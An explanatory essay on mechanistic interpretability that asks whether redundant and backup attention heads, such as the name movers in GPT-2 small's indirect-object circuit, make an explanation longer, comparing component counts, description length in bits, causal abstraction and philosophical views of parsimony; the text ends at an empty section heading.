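# Do redundant copies of a mechanism make the explanation of a neural network longer?

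## Backup heads and two ways to size an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so the finished network needs explaining even to the people who built it.

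Explanations of neural networks usually list parts of the network and the function of each part. In trained networks, several parts often do the same job, and some do it only when others are missing. To measure how long an explanation has to be, one must therefore decide how much a duplicate adds to its length. The best-known example of such duplication comes from a small language model that fills in a missing name.

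### Inside a transformer

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and it assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers around a shared channel, the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which starts the stream at that token's position. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial list and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits.

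A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The heads in a layer work in parallel, independently of one another, and move information from one token's position to another's. Each head determines which earlier tokens to draw on (its attention pattern) and, separately, what to read there and what to write at the destination. Since every head adds its output to a common sum, two heads can push the same logit in the same direction without interfering with each other. The output of a head in a later layer can also depend on whether an earlier head wrote something and what it wrote.

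GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and about 124 million weights. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use it because they understand its internals unusually well.

To find out what a component such as a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means they remove it or replace its output with an uninformative value, and see what changes. The crudest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeros, so they instead replaced a head's output with its mean over sentences with the same grammatical form but unrelated names. The mean preserves whatever stays constant across those sentences, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, and removes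 whatever varies, such as which name it is. The intact model is the model with nothing ablated.

A circuit is a set of components said to carry out one behaviour. Formally, the model is a graph with components as nodes and connections as edges, and a circuit is a subgraph. Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit by ablating every head outside it and measuring how well the model still performs.

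### The indirect object task

They studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is John, the subject. They call the task indirect object identification. They built their test sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the intact model averaged 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

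A person could solve the task with a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Throw out any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does much the same, and they found the heads responsible by working backwards from the logits. Their main tool, path patching, runs the model on a normal sentence but replaces one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three random names. The replacement affects the rest of the model only along chosen paths. If the logit difference drops when the replacement acts directly on the logits, the head was helping to write the answer. They then looked for the heads that feed those heads, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

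| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Leave a record of "John" at the word after its first occurrence |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
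| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little in the intact model and move the name once the name movers are gone |

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With all heads outside it ablated, the circuit reaches 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout, so their explanation covers only the attention heads.

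This list contains duplicates even without the backups. Two classes of head detect the repeated name, four heads pass the signal on, and three write the answer. Wang and colleagues remark that each type of head has many copies, and their worry that they had missed some led them to their oddest result.

### Removing the name movers

The researchers ablated all three name movers at once to make sure they had found every head that moves the name. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name.

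They then repeated the path patching experiment on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly to the answer before the ablation were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers pushed less hard against the right name than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now pushed towards it. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair. The name movers, which do the job in the intact model, are called the primary heads. A backup head contributes little in the intact model and more once the primary heads are ablated.

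Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight backup heads "arbitrarily", keeping those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the ablation. The count deserves some caution, because a stricter threshold would have given fewer backups and a looser one perhaps more. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, and that the eight heads do not all work alike. They hypothesize that the backups arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks that can work without any one part.

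Later measurements support the basic finding, with somewhat different numbers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads and saw the logit difference fall from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of about 11%. The eight backups were already contributing in the intact model, and the removal roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. The word "backup" may mislead, since Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads are counterweights already at work in the intact model, and that the ablation releases their opposition.

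### Counting components and counting bits

The simplest way to measure the size of an explanation is to count the components it lists. By this component count, the explanation of the indirect object task has size 26, and 11 of those components are name movers or their backups.

The number of components in an explanation depends on the criterion for including them. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the same model on the same task. They took two sentences with different right answers, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token of one sentence with those from the other, and checked whether the model switched its answer. In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to switch it more than 90% of the time, and no single head or pair was. In five models of the same architecture, trained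 alike except for the random seed, two heads were enough. Both 26 and 3 are valid counts for GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues were listing every head they found to have a part in the task rather than the fewest that can switch the answer.

Description length measures an explanation in bits. It comes from the minimum description length principle, a theory of inference in which the best account of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a short program can print with a loop. Grünwald's version has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. Another string records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string. In the repeated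 string, the blocks after the first add almost nothing to the program's length, and a program for 5,000 blocks would have exactly the same length.

Real data seldom repeat so neatly, and for that the theory has the two-part code. Write D for the data and H for a hypothesis about them. The total length is

L(H) + L(D given H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits well, this second number is small, because only its errors remain to be sent.

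Suppose 20 of the 10,000 digits in the repeated string have flipped. The hypothesis "0001, 2,500 times" still takes 344 bits. Identifying one position among 10,000 takes 14 bits, so the corrections take 280. The total is 624 bits, plus a few to state the number of corrections, which is still about a sixteenth of the length of the literal string. With about 690 flipped digits, the description under this particular code would be about as long as the literal string.

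Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, so a careless choice of code makes the result arbitrary. Neural networks add another difficulty. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the two-part code as a message in which Alice sends Bob a model and then the data given the model. They note that Alice must round a network's weights to some precision before sending them, and her choice of precision changes the balance between the two parts.

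Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the code to explanations by replacing the data with the trained network's behaviour and the hypothesis with the explanation. L(H) then measures how complex the explanation is, and L(D given H) measures how much correction it needs to match the network. This leaves open what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the weights it uses on a given input, and of the computation it performs. It treats a short description of the weights as only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

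The number of components and the description length in bits can disagree in either direction. The repeated string has many parts but a short description. For the opposite case, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a network could in principle store an entire body of text as one long string of digits in a single weight. That weight would count as one connection, but its description length would be enormous.

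### Eleven things, one thing, or one thing and some bits

The three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small add eleven items to an explanation that lists heads. Someone who cares about the algorithm may count them as one item, since "copy the remaining name to the output" describes the job whichever head performs it. A third option is to describe the job once, then add the bits needed to specify each head's location and how it differs from the shared description.

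These answers differ widely. By a rough calculation from the model's dimensions, each head has four matrices of 49,152 weights, or 196,608 in total, so eleven heads written out in full come to about 2.2 million. If the heads were exact copies, one set of weights and ten short pointers would be enough. If they only produced similar outputs on sentences about Mary and John, the corrections might take nearly as many numbers as writing out every head separately. The answer also depends on what the explanation has to get right. An account of the intact model can leave out almost everything about the backups, but they have to be included if the account must predict a fall of only 5% after the ablation, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires.

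The choice affects irreducible-complexity arguments, which hold that no faithful explanation of a network is much shorter than the network itself. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that terabytes of weights are unlikely to be distillable into a paragraph. Redundancy supports such arguments if every copy counts in full, because it makes explanations longer. But if extra copies add little to the length, some of a network's bulk is repetition that a faithful explanation can leave out.

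## The case for counting every copy

On the strictest view, a second copy of a mechanism adds as much to an explanation as the first did. The argument is that an explanation of a network should predict what the network will do when someone ablates (removes) parts of it. If the network has backups, the explanation can do this only if it lists every component that could produce the behaviour. An account of GPT-2 small that named only the three name movers would wrongly predict that removing them makes the model fail the indirect object task.

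Such predictions also matter in practice. Gong and colleagues point out that an analysis of the intact model can seem to locate or even remove a behaviour when the computation has only moved to other heads. Someone who wanted to delete a harmful behaviour would need to know about every copy of the mechanism behind it, including the idle ones.

### Two identical circuits and an OR

Wang and colleagues make the argument with a toy model, M, which contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each circuit is a chain, so it stops working if it loses any one component. M runs both chains and combines their results with a logical OR, so it gets the answer right if at least one chain works. Wang and colleagues want an explanation of M to include both circuits, because M uses both.

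They turn this into a test with three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference after ablating everything outside C, and C∖K is C without the components in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the intact model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C, so the circuit and the model still match after both lose the same components.
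- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, v makes a difference in at least one version of the circuit, damaged or not.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each chain has five components and that M scores 3.5 when at least one chain works and 0 when neither does. C₁ alone scores 3.5, so it is perfectly faithful. To test its completeness, let K be C₁ and remove it from both the explanation and the model. The explanation is now empty and scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 3.5, so C₁ is incomplete. An explanation that lists both chains contains everything in the model, so the two scores agree for every choice of K.

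| Explanation | Component count | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ alone | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Minimality does not remove the second chain. Take any component v in C₁ and let K be C₂. Without C₂, the circuit is C₁ and scores 3.5. Removing v as well breaks the chain, and the score falls to 0. The minimality score of v is therefore 3.5. The same reasoning with the chains swapped covers every component of C₂, so all ten components pass. With n copies of the chain, 5n components would pass.

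This result depends on being free to choose K. If K had to be empty, removing v would change nothing, because the other chain would still work. Every component of both chains would then look useless, although the model cannot do the task without at least one chain. Removing components one at a time is therefore a poor way to decide what an explanation can omit.

### Which copy to leave out

Real circuits are more complicated than two separate chains, but they seem to contain OR gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately to a sum.

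They then work out the smallest set of connections that meets each criterion. A faithful circuit needs every connection into the AND and ADDER gates but only one into each OR gate. They test completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues do, by ablating the whole circuit and checking that the model fails. Under this test, a complete circuit needs every connection into the OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate, since losing one input disables an AND gate. An OR gate with four interchangeable inputs thus adds one connection to a faithful explanation and four to a complete one.

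When Chen and colleagues sorted the connections that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect object task by gate type, they found that nearly every OR gate took its inputs from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. But the three name movers reach the output through an ADDER gate, which sums their contributions. Copies that add up in this way belong in the explanation whether or not anyone ablates them, so the argument from ablation is needed only for copies that feed an OR gate.

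The same experiments point to another reason for listing every copy, since choosing just one is arbitrary. One standard search method, ACDC, goes through the connections in order and deletes those that make no difference. If there are two copies, it deletes the one it reaches first and keeps the other. A second method, Edge Pruning, learns which connections to keep, and which copy it keeps depends on the random values it starts from. Chen and colleagues ran the methods with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. At 5,000 connections, circuits from ordinary Edge Pruning differed from one another by about 510 more connections, on average, than circuits from a version that recovers whole OR gates.

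### The criteria applied to GPT-2 small

The real circuit of 26 heads has a faithfulness gap of 0.46 out of F(M) = 3.56, which is where the 87% figure comes from. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers, and three of the heads that detect the repeated name. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap is only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone the shorter explanation is at least as good as the longer one.

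Completeness distinguishes the full circuit from the naive one, up to a point. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. The full circuit tracked the model well under both kinds of removal, but the model performed much better than the naive circuit when the same heads were removed from both.

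They then used a greedy search, building up K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. This found sets for which the full circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference, and the naive circuit scored about as badly. The sets make little sense to a human reader. One combines two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. So the 26 heads fail the strict version of the criterion that justified listing the backups. A list that passed would presumably be longer, but nobody knows by how much.

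Another worry is that a component count gives every head the same weight, although their minimality scores vary enormously. Removing one of the duplicate token heads lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, while removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 lowers it from 0.45 to 0.41, an effect about thirty times smaller. Every head in the circuit passes the minimality test, but the threshold is low (1% of the intact logit difference) and applies only to the size of the change. Name mover 9.6 therefore passes even though removing it, with the other two name movers already gone, raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

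### Finding copies that are not yet doing anything

If an explanation must list idle copies, researchers need a way to find them, and ordinary ablation is bad at this. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects the difficulty to two old problems in the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own, so removing any one changes nothing. In preemption, a backup cause acts only if the first fails. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and concludes that methods based on ablation probably miss many more components than researchers expect.

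Gong and colleagues prove a version of this. Their proof constructs a small model with a primary set S, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w,

where w is the contribution that produces the answer, q is 1 while S is present and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. The irrelevant component also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula. While S is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b does nothing, and so does nudging it slightly. The same holds for n. Anyone who measures the two components separately in the intact model gets identical readings. Once S is gone, the bracket equals b, and the backup supplies the whole answer.

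Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after S is gone) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model).

The effect is the change in the logits. E is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. A backup gets a high score because its effect grows between the two conditions, while a head that matters equally in both gets zero, however important it is.

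Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as S, ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small by this score, and checked the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had listed. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a random backup from the list outranks a random other head 94% of the time. The best standard attribution score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. For example, head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference rises from +0.07 to +0.21 once the name movers are removed, while that of a random comparison head stays near zero.

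The ranking also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbs the model about as much as removing the name movers does. With the 16 closest matches in place of the name movers, the AUC averaged only about 0.40.

The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, and it assumes a perfectly idle backup, whereas real backups show some activity. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracks that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking alone reached 0.93. So researchers can sometimes spot likely copies without ablation, but they still need it to confirm that a head takes over.

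Adding the newly found heads makes the explanation more complete. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and a proposed circuit, then compared how far the logit difference fell in each. When the circuit had no backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding the eight documented backups reduced it to 0.30. With eight random heads, the gap was 0.50.

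However, these figures do not show how many copies there are, because Gong and colleagues fixed the number at eight. Only four of their eight heads are on Wang and colleagues' list. A cruder ranking, based only on each head's effect after the removal, included just one of the documented backups and still reduced the gap to 0.18, so quite different lists of the same length can narrow it.

The eleven name movers and backups are not the only heads that can do the job. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 from its intact value of 2.57, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, about twice the sum of those two reductions. That is roughly how an OR behaves, but about half of the logit difference remains, so anyone who wants to list every component that could carry the behaviour would have to look for more.

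### Counting connections

Heads are coarse units, and some researchers count connections instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, channel inside an attention head, or point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A connection is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two connections.

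They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of performance with everything else ablated, and they measured the model's interpretability by the number of connections in that circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss (the error that training reduces). The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type forward from the mark.

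Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so using them is not a practical way to shorten the explanation of a frontier model.

Counting connections does not by itself favour counting every copy. A search for the smallest circuit that performs well selects for faithfulness, and in the toy model it would return one chain and drop the other. But Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place, and performance collapsed. Ablating one chain in the toy model would do no harm, so the sparse models probably have no full spare copy of these circuits. Sparse training discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs for a concept, so some of the 16-fold reduction may come from having fewer copies, although Gao and colleagues do not measure how much.

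Gao and colleagues found a duplicate in one circuit and merged it. The circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, and attention layers 2 and 3 both write the depth to the same channel. The two signals were highly correlated. The researchers ablated layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate, which gave them a simpler description. As a check, they replaced layer 3's signal with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.004 when they set the signal to zero. They warn that such merging can hide superposition, in which a network packs several concepts into the same neurons. Someone who counts every copy would add that the merged description may wrongly predict what happens when layer 2 fails.

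### Heads, neurons or weights

The number of components in an explanation depends on what counts as a component. Name mover head 9.9 can be counted as one head or as 196,608 weights. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues list 26 heads, while Chen and colleagues compare circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. If the size of an explanation can be 26 or 5,000 depending on the unit chosen, that size is hard to see as a fact about the network.

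Changing the unit can even reverse a comparison. Take one mechanism that consists of a single head and another that consists of 50 neurons. Counted in heads and neurons, the second is 50 times larger. But a neuron in GPT-2 small has about 1,536 weights, so the 50 neurons have 76,800 between them, and by weights the head is more than twice as large. (These are rough calculations from the model's dimensions.)

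The usual reply is to choose one unit and compare only within it. Gao and colleagues compare the number of connections in sparse and ordinary models at equal loss, while Chen and colleagues hold the number of connections constant and ask which method finds the more complete circuit. The figure of 16 is meaningful even though the raw counts behind it would change under another definition of a node.

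Adding an exact copy of a circuit doubles its size, whether we measure size in heads, neurons, connections or weights. The exception is a unit large enough to contain several copies, such as a subcomponent that spans heads. Three name movers could then count as one item.

The method of ablation matters as well as the choice of unit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* concerns components that ablation overlooks, but two kinds of ablation can also give contradictory results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of a group of neurons in language models from three families. Setting the neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their outputs with values from other inputs. The findings about backups in GPT-2 small seem to depend less on the method. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four kinds of replacement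 value, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

Completeness requires an explanation to mention every copy, but it doesn't determine how long each mention must be. Each copy adds the same length because length is measured by counting connections. Gao and colleagues note that it takes roughly log N bits to specify which of a model's N possible weights a given connection is. In a model with a billion possible weights, that is about 30 bits per connection. A second copy of a nine-connection circuit therefore adds about 270 bits, as the first did, because this code cannot refer back to a circuit it has already described.

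## The case for counting the algorithm once

The opposite view is that a second copy of a mechanism adds nothing to an explanation. On this view, an explanation states the algorithm that the network runs, and the number of parts that run it is an implementation detail. For example, the description of a sorting algorithm doesn't get longer when the algorithm runs on four processors instead of one.

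The idea goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing machine. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. They point out that researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation, down to each weight, and still do not understand the network. Researchers lack an account at the higher levels. That account must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, since a different algorithm could give the same outputs.

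A causal argument also supports treating copies as one thing. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In the toy model with two identical chains joined by an OR, each chain is sufficient but neither is necessary, so only the two chains together are both necessary and sufficient.

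An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo also supports counting the algorithm once. He imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red, which then pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson color caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the example to argue that an explanation should describe a cause at the level of detail that makes a difference to the effect. Their argument concerns the values of a single variable, but the reasoning extends to copies. Naming head 9.9 as the reason GPT-2 small answers "Mary" wrongly suggests that the model would have answered differently without it.

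### Three heads, one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Here the detailed model is the network, whose variables are the outputs of its parts, and the simple model is an algorithm with a few variables. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables and a rule for translating the group's state into a value of that variable. The groups cannot overlap, and network variables that belong to no group have no counterpart in the algorithm.

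*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives an example from Beckers and Halpern (2019) in which a detailed model has a variable for each voter and the simple model has only three groups of voters.

The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if it stays correct when someone intervenes. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from network states to algorithm states. The condition is

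τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish. Merging variables turns several copies into one item.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the state of a group. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, replacing the group's state with the recorded one, and makes the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

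Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Four neurons in its first hidden layer align with the variable "the first pair matches", and the other four with "the second pair matches". The alignment leaves out the remaining hidden neurons. The algorithm gives the same output as the network on all 81 inputs and on every swap, including the 531,441 that replace both variables at once.

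In principle, the same method works for the name movers. Let N be the remaining name, aligned with the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token. The base is the sentence about Mary and John, and the source is the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, so that the right answer is John. If N correctly describes the three heads, putting their source outputs into the base run should change the model's answer from Mary to John.

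He and colleagues found their set of three heads using swaps of this kind, testing all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small. But they were looking for a small set rather than heads with the same function, so their result does not show that the name movers in particular form one variable.

Backups complicate the test. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that interpretability methods rely on, including that swapping activations does not activate dormant parallel circuits. If the backup heads kept writing "Mary" after the swap, the model might not change its answer even though N describes the name movers correctly. One remedy is to put the eight backups in the same group as the name movers. The algorithm still has one variable for this step, which now covers eleven heads.

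### The same algorithm in different heads

If the algorithm is what matters, it should stay the same when the heads that run it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of language models each saved at 154 points in training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model stayed just as good at the indirect object task.

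To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much the model relied on each of its three steps:

1. Heads that detect the repeated name inform the S-inhibition heads.
2. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers.
3. The name movers write the answer, with help from heads that push down the wrong name.

The score for a step is the effect of ablating the heads responsible for it, divided by the effect of ablating every head that could influence it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, they stayed fairly steady from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

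The number of components was less stable. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on this task, and circuits sometimes grew or shrank considerably during training. If length is measured by counting components, the explanation tends to be longer for larger models, even though roughly the same three steps describe the circuit.

This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm is stable, but the scores are coarse. They measure how much a type of head matters, so the heads could change in detail without affecting the scores. The models also differed in some ways. For example, the 160-million-weight model, unlike the larger ones, did not use duplicate token heads. Tigges and colleagues caution that there may be less stability on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

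More recent studies compare models trained separately from different random seeds. He et al. examined ten training runs of the same Pythia model, all of which got between 91% and 99% of the indirect object sentences right. The smallest set of heads that carried the answer had one head in two runs, two in four runs, three in three runs, and five in the last. If all ten models run the same algorithm, their explanations differ in length by up to a factor of five when we count components, but are equally long when we count the algorithm once. He et al. did not compare the models' algorithms, so it remains a conjecture that they are the same.

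Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small GPT-like models of 26 designs, running most designs 50 times. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads. One would expect this pattern if training determines what the model computes more firmly than which head computes it. However, two heads with similar attention patterns can still do different things with the information they attend to.

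A stable algorithm must also describe the model correctly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the usual sentence, so both names occurred twice. The three-step algorithm discards every repeated name, so it has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still scored the right name higher, with a logit difference of 2.12, compared with 3.48 on ordinary sentences. The circuit that Nainani and colleagues found for this behavior contained all the same heads, plus some extra connections.

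In this case, the list of heads carried over to the new sentences, but the three-step algorithm did not. An algorithm covering both kinds of sentence would presumably be longer. Anyone who measures an explanation by its algorithm has to check that the algorithm isn't short merely because it omits part of what the model does.

### Rotated copies in vision networks

The clearest case for describing a mechanism once comes from image recognition. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied networks in which many neurons are transformed versions of one another. In one family, each neuron detects curves at a different orientation, so rotating the image moves the response from one neuron to another. This property, called equivariance, lets a researcher describe a single curve detector and then give an angle for each of the others. Olah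 and colleagues compare this to noticing that a computer program uses the same function in many places, which the reader has to understand only once.

The saving is larger for connections than for neurons. Suppose ten curve detectors at evenly spaced angles each receive input from ten simpler detectors at the same ten angles. That makes 100 connections to explain. If the strength of a connection depends only on the difference between the two detectors' angles, ten values describe all 100 connections, and the description becomes ten times shorter.

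However, curve detectors are copies in a different sense from name movers. Each one responds to curves that the others miss, so the network needs all of them, and an explanation that left out their angles would be incomplete. Equivariance therefore supports describing the mechanism once, but each further copy still adds some length to the explanation.

### Fewer kinds or fewer things

Philosophers have a similar dispute about simplicity. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis distinguished qualitative parsimony (positing few kinds of thing) from quantitative parsimony (positing few things of each kind). He thought only the first was a virtue, and he used the distinction to defend his view that there are countless possible worlds as real as ours. Everyone already believes in one world, he argued, so the others are more things of a familiar kind. By this standard, an explanation with eleven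 name-copying heads is as simple as one with a single head.

Daniel Nolan replied in *Quantitative Parsimony* (1997) that the number of things a theory posits matters, as well as the number of kinds. When energy and spin seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay, physicists posited one unseen particle, the neutrino, to carry them away. Nobody took seriously the idea that many lesser particles shared the missing amounts, though it would have fitted the measurements equally well and also added just one new kind of particle.

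Neither argument transfers directly to neural networks. Lewis and Nolan discuss which unobserved things to believe in, whereas anyone can count the heads in GPT-2 small. Parsimony can be a reason to prefer one description over another, but the number of heads is the same under either description.

The number of copies in a network can also matter because it helps determine the size of an effect. The name movers' outputs add up, so the strength of the intact model's preference depends on how many name movers there are and how strong each output is. The rule "copy the remaining name" predicts the answer "Mary" but not odds of 35 to 1.

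Philip Kitcher's unificationism is closer to the question, because it is a theory of explanation. In papers from 1981 and 1989, Kitcher proposed that science explains by deriving many facts from few argument patterns. An argument pattern is a derivation with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling them. Newtonian mechanics, for example, uses the same pattern for a falling stone and for the Moon. Kitcher counts the patterns, not how often each is used. Further uses count in a theory's favour, because the pattern then covers more facts.

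For the name movers, the pattern might be "head H attends to the name that the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed, and raises its logit". Three heads can take the place of H, so the explanation uses this one pattern three times.

Kitcher also requires patterns to be stringent, because a pattern that fits anything has no explanatory value. For example, "Head H reads something and writes something" fits all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The pattern for name movers has to exclude the negative name movers. It also needs instructions that specify which heads may replace H. These instructions get longer with every copy, but Kitcher's count doesn't include their length.

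### What the algorithm leaves out

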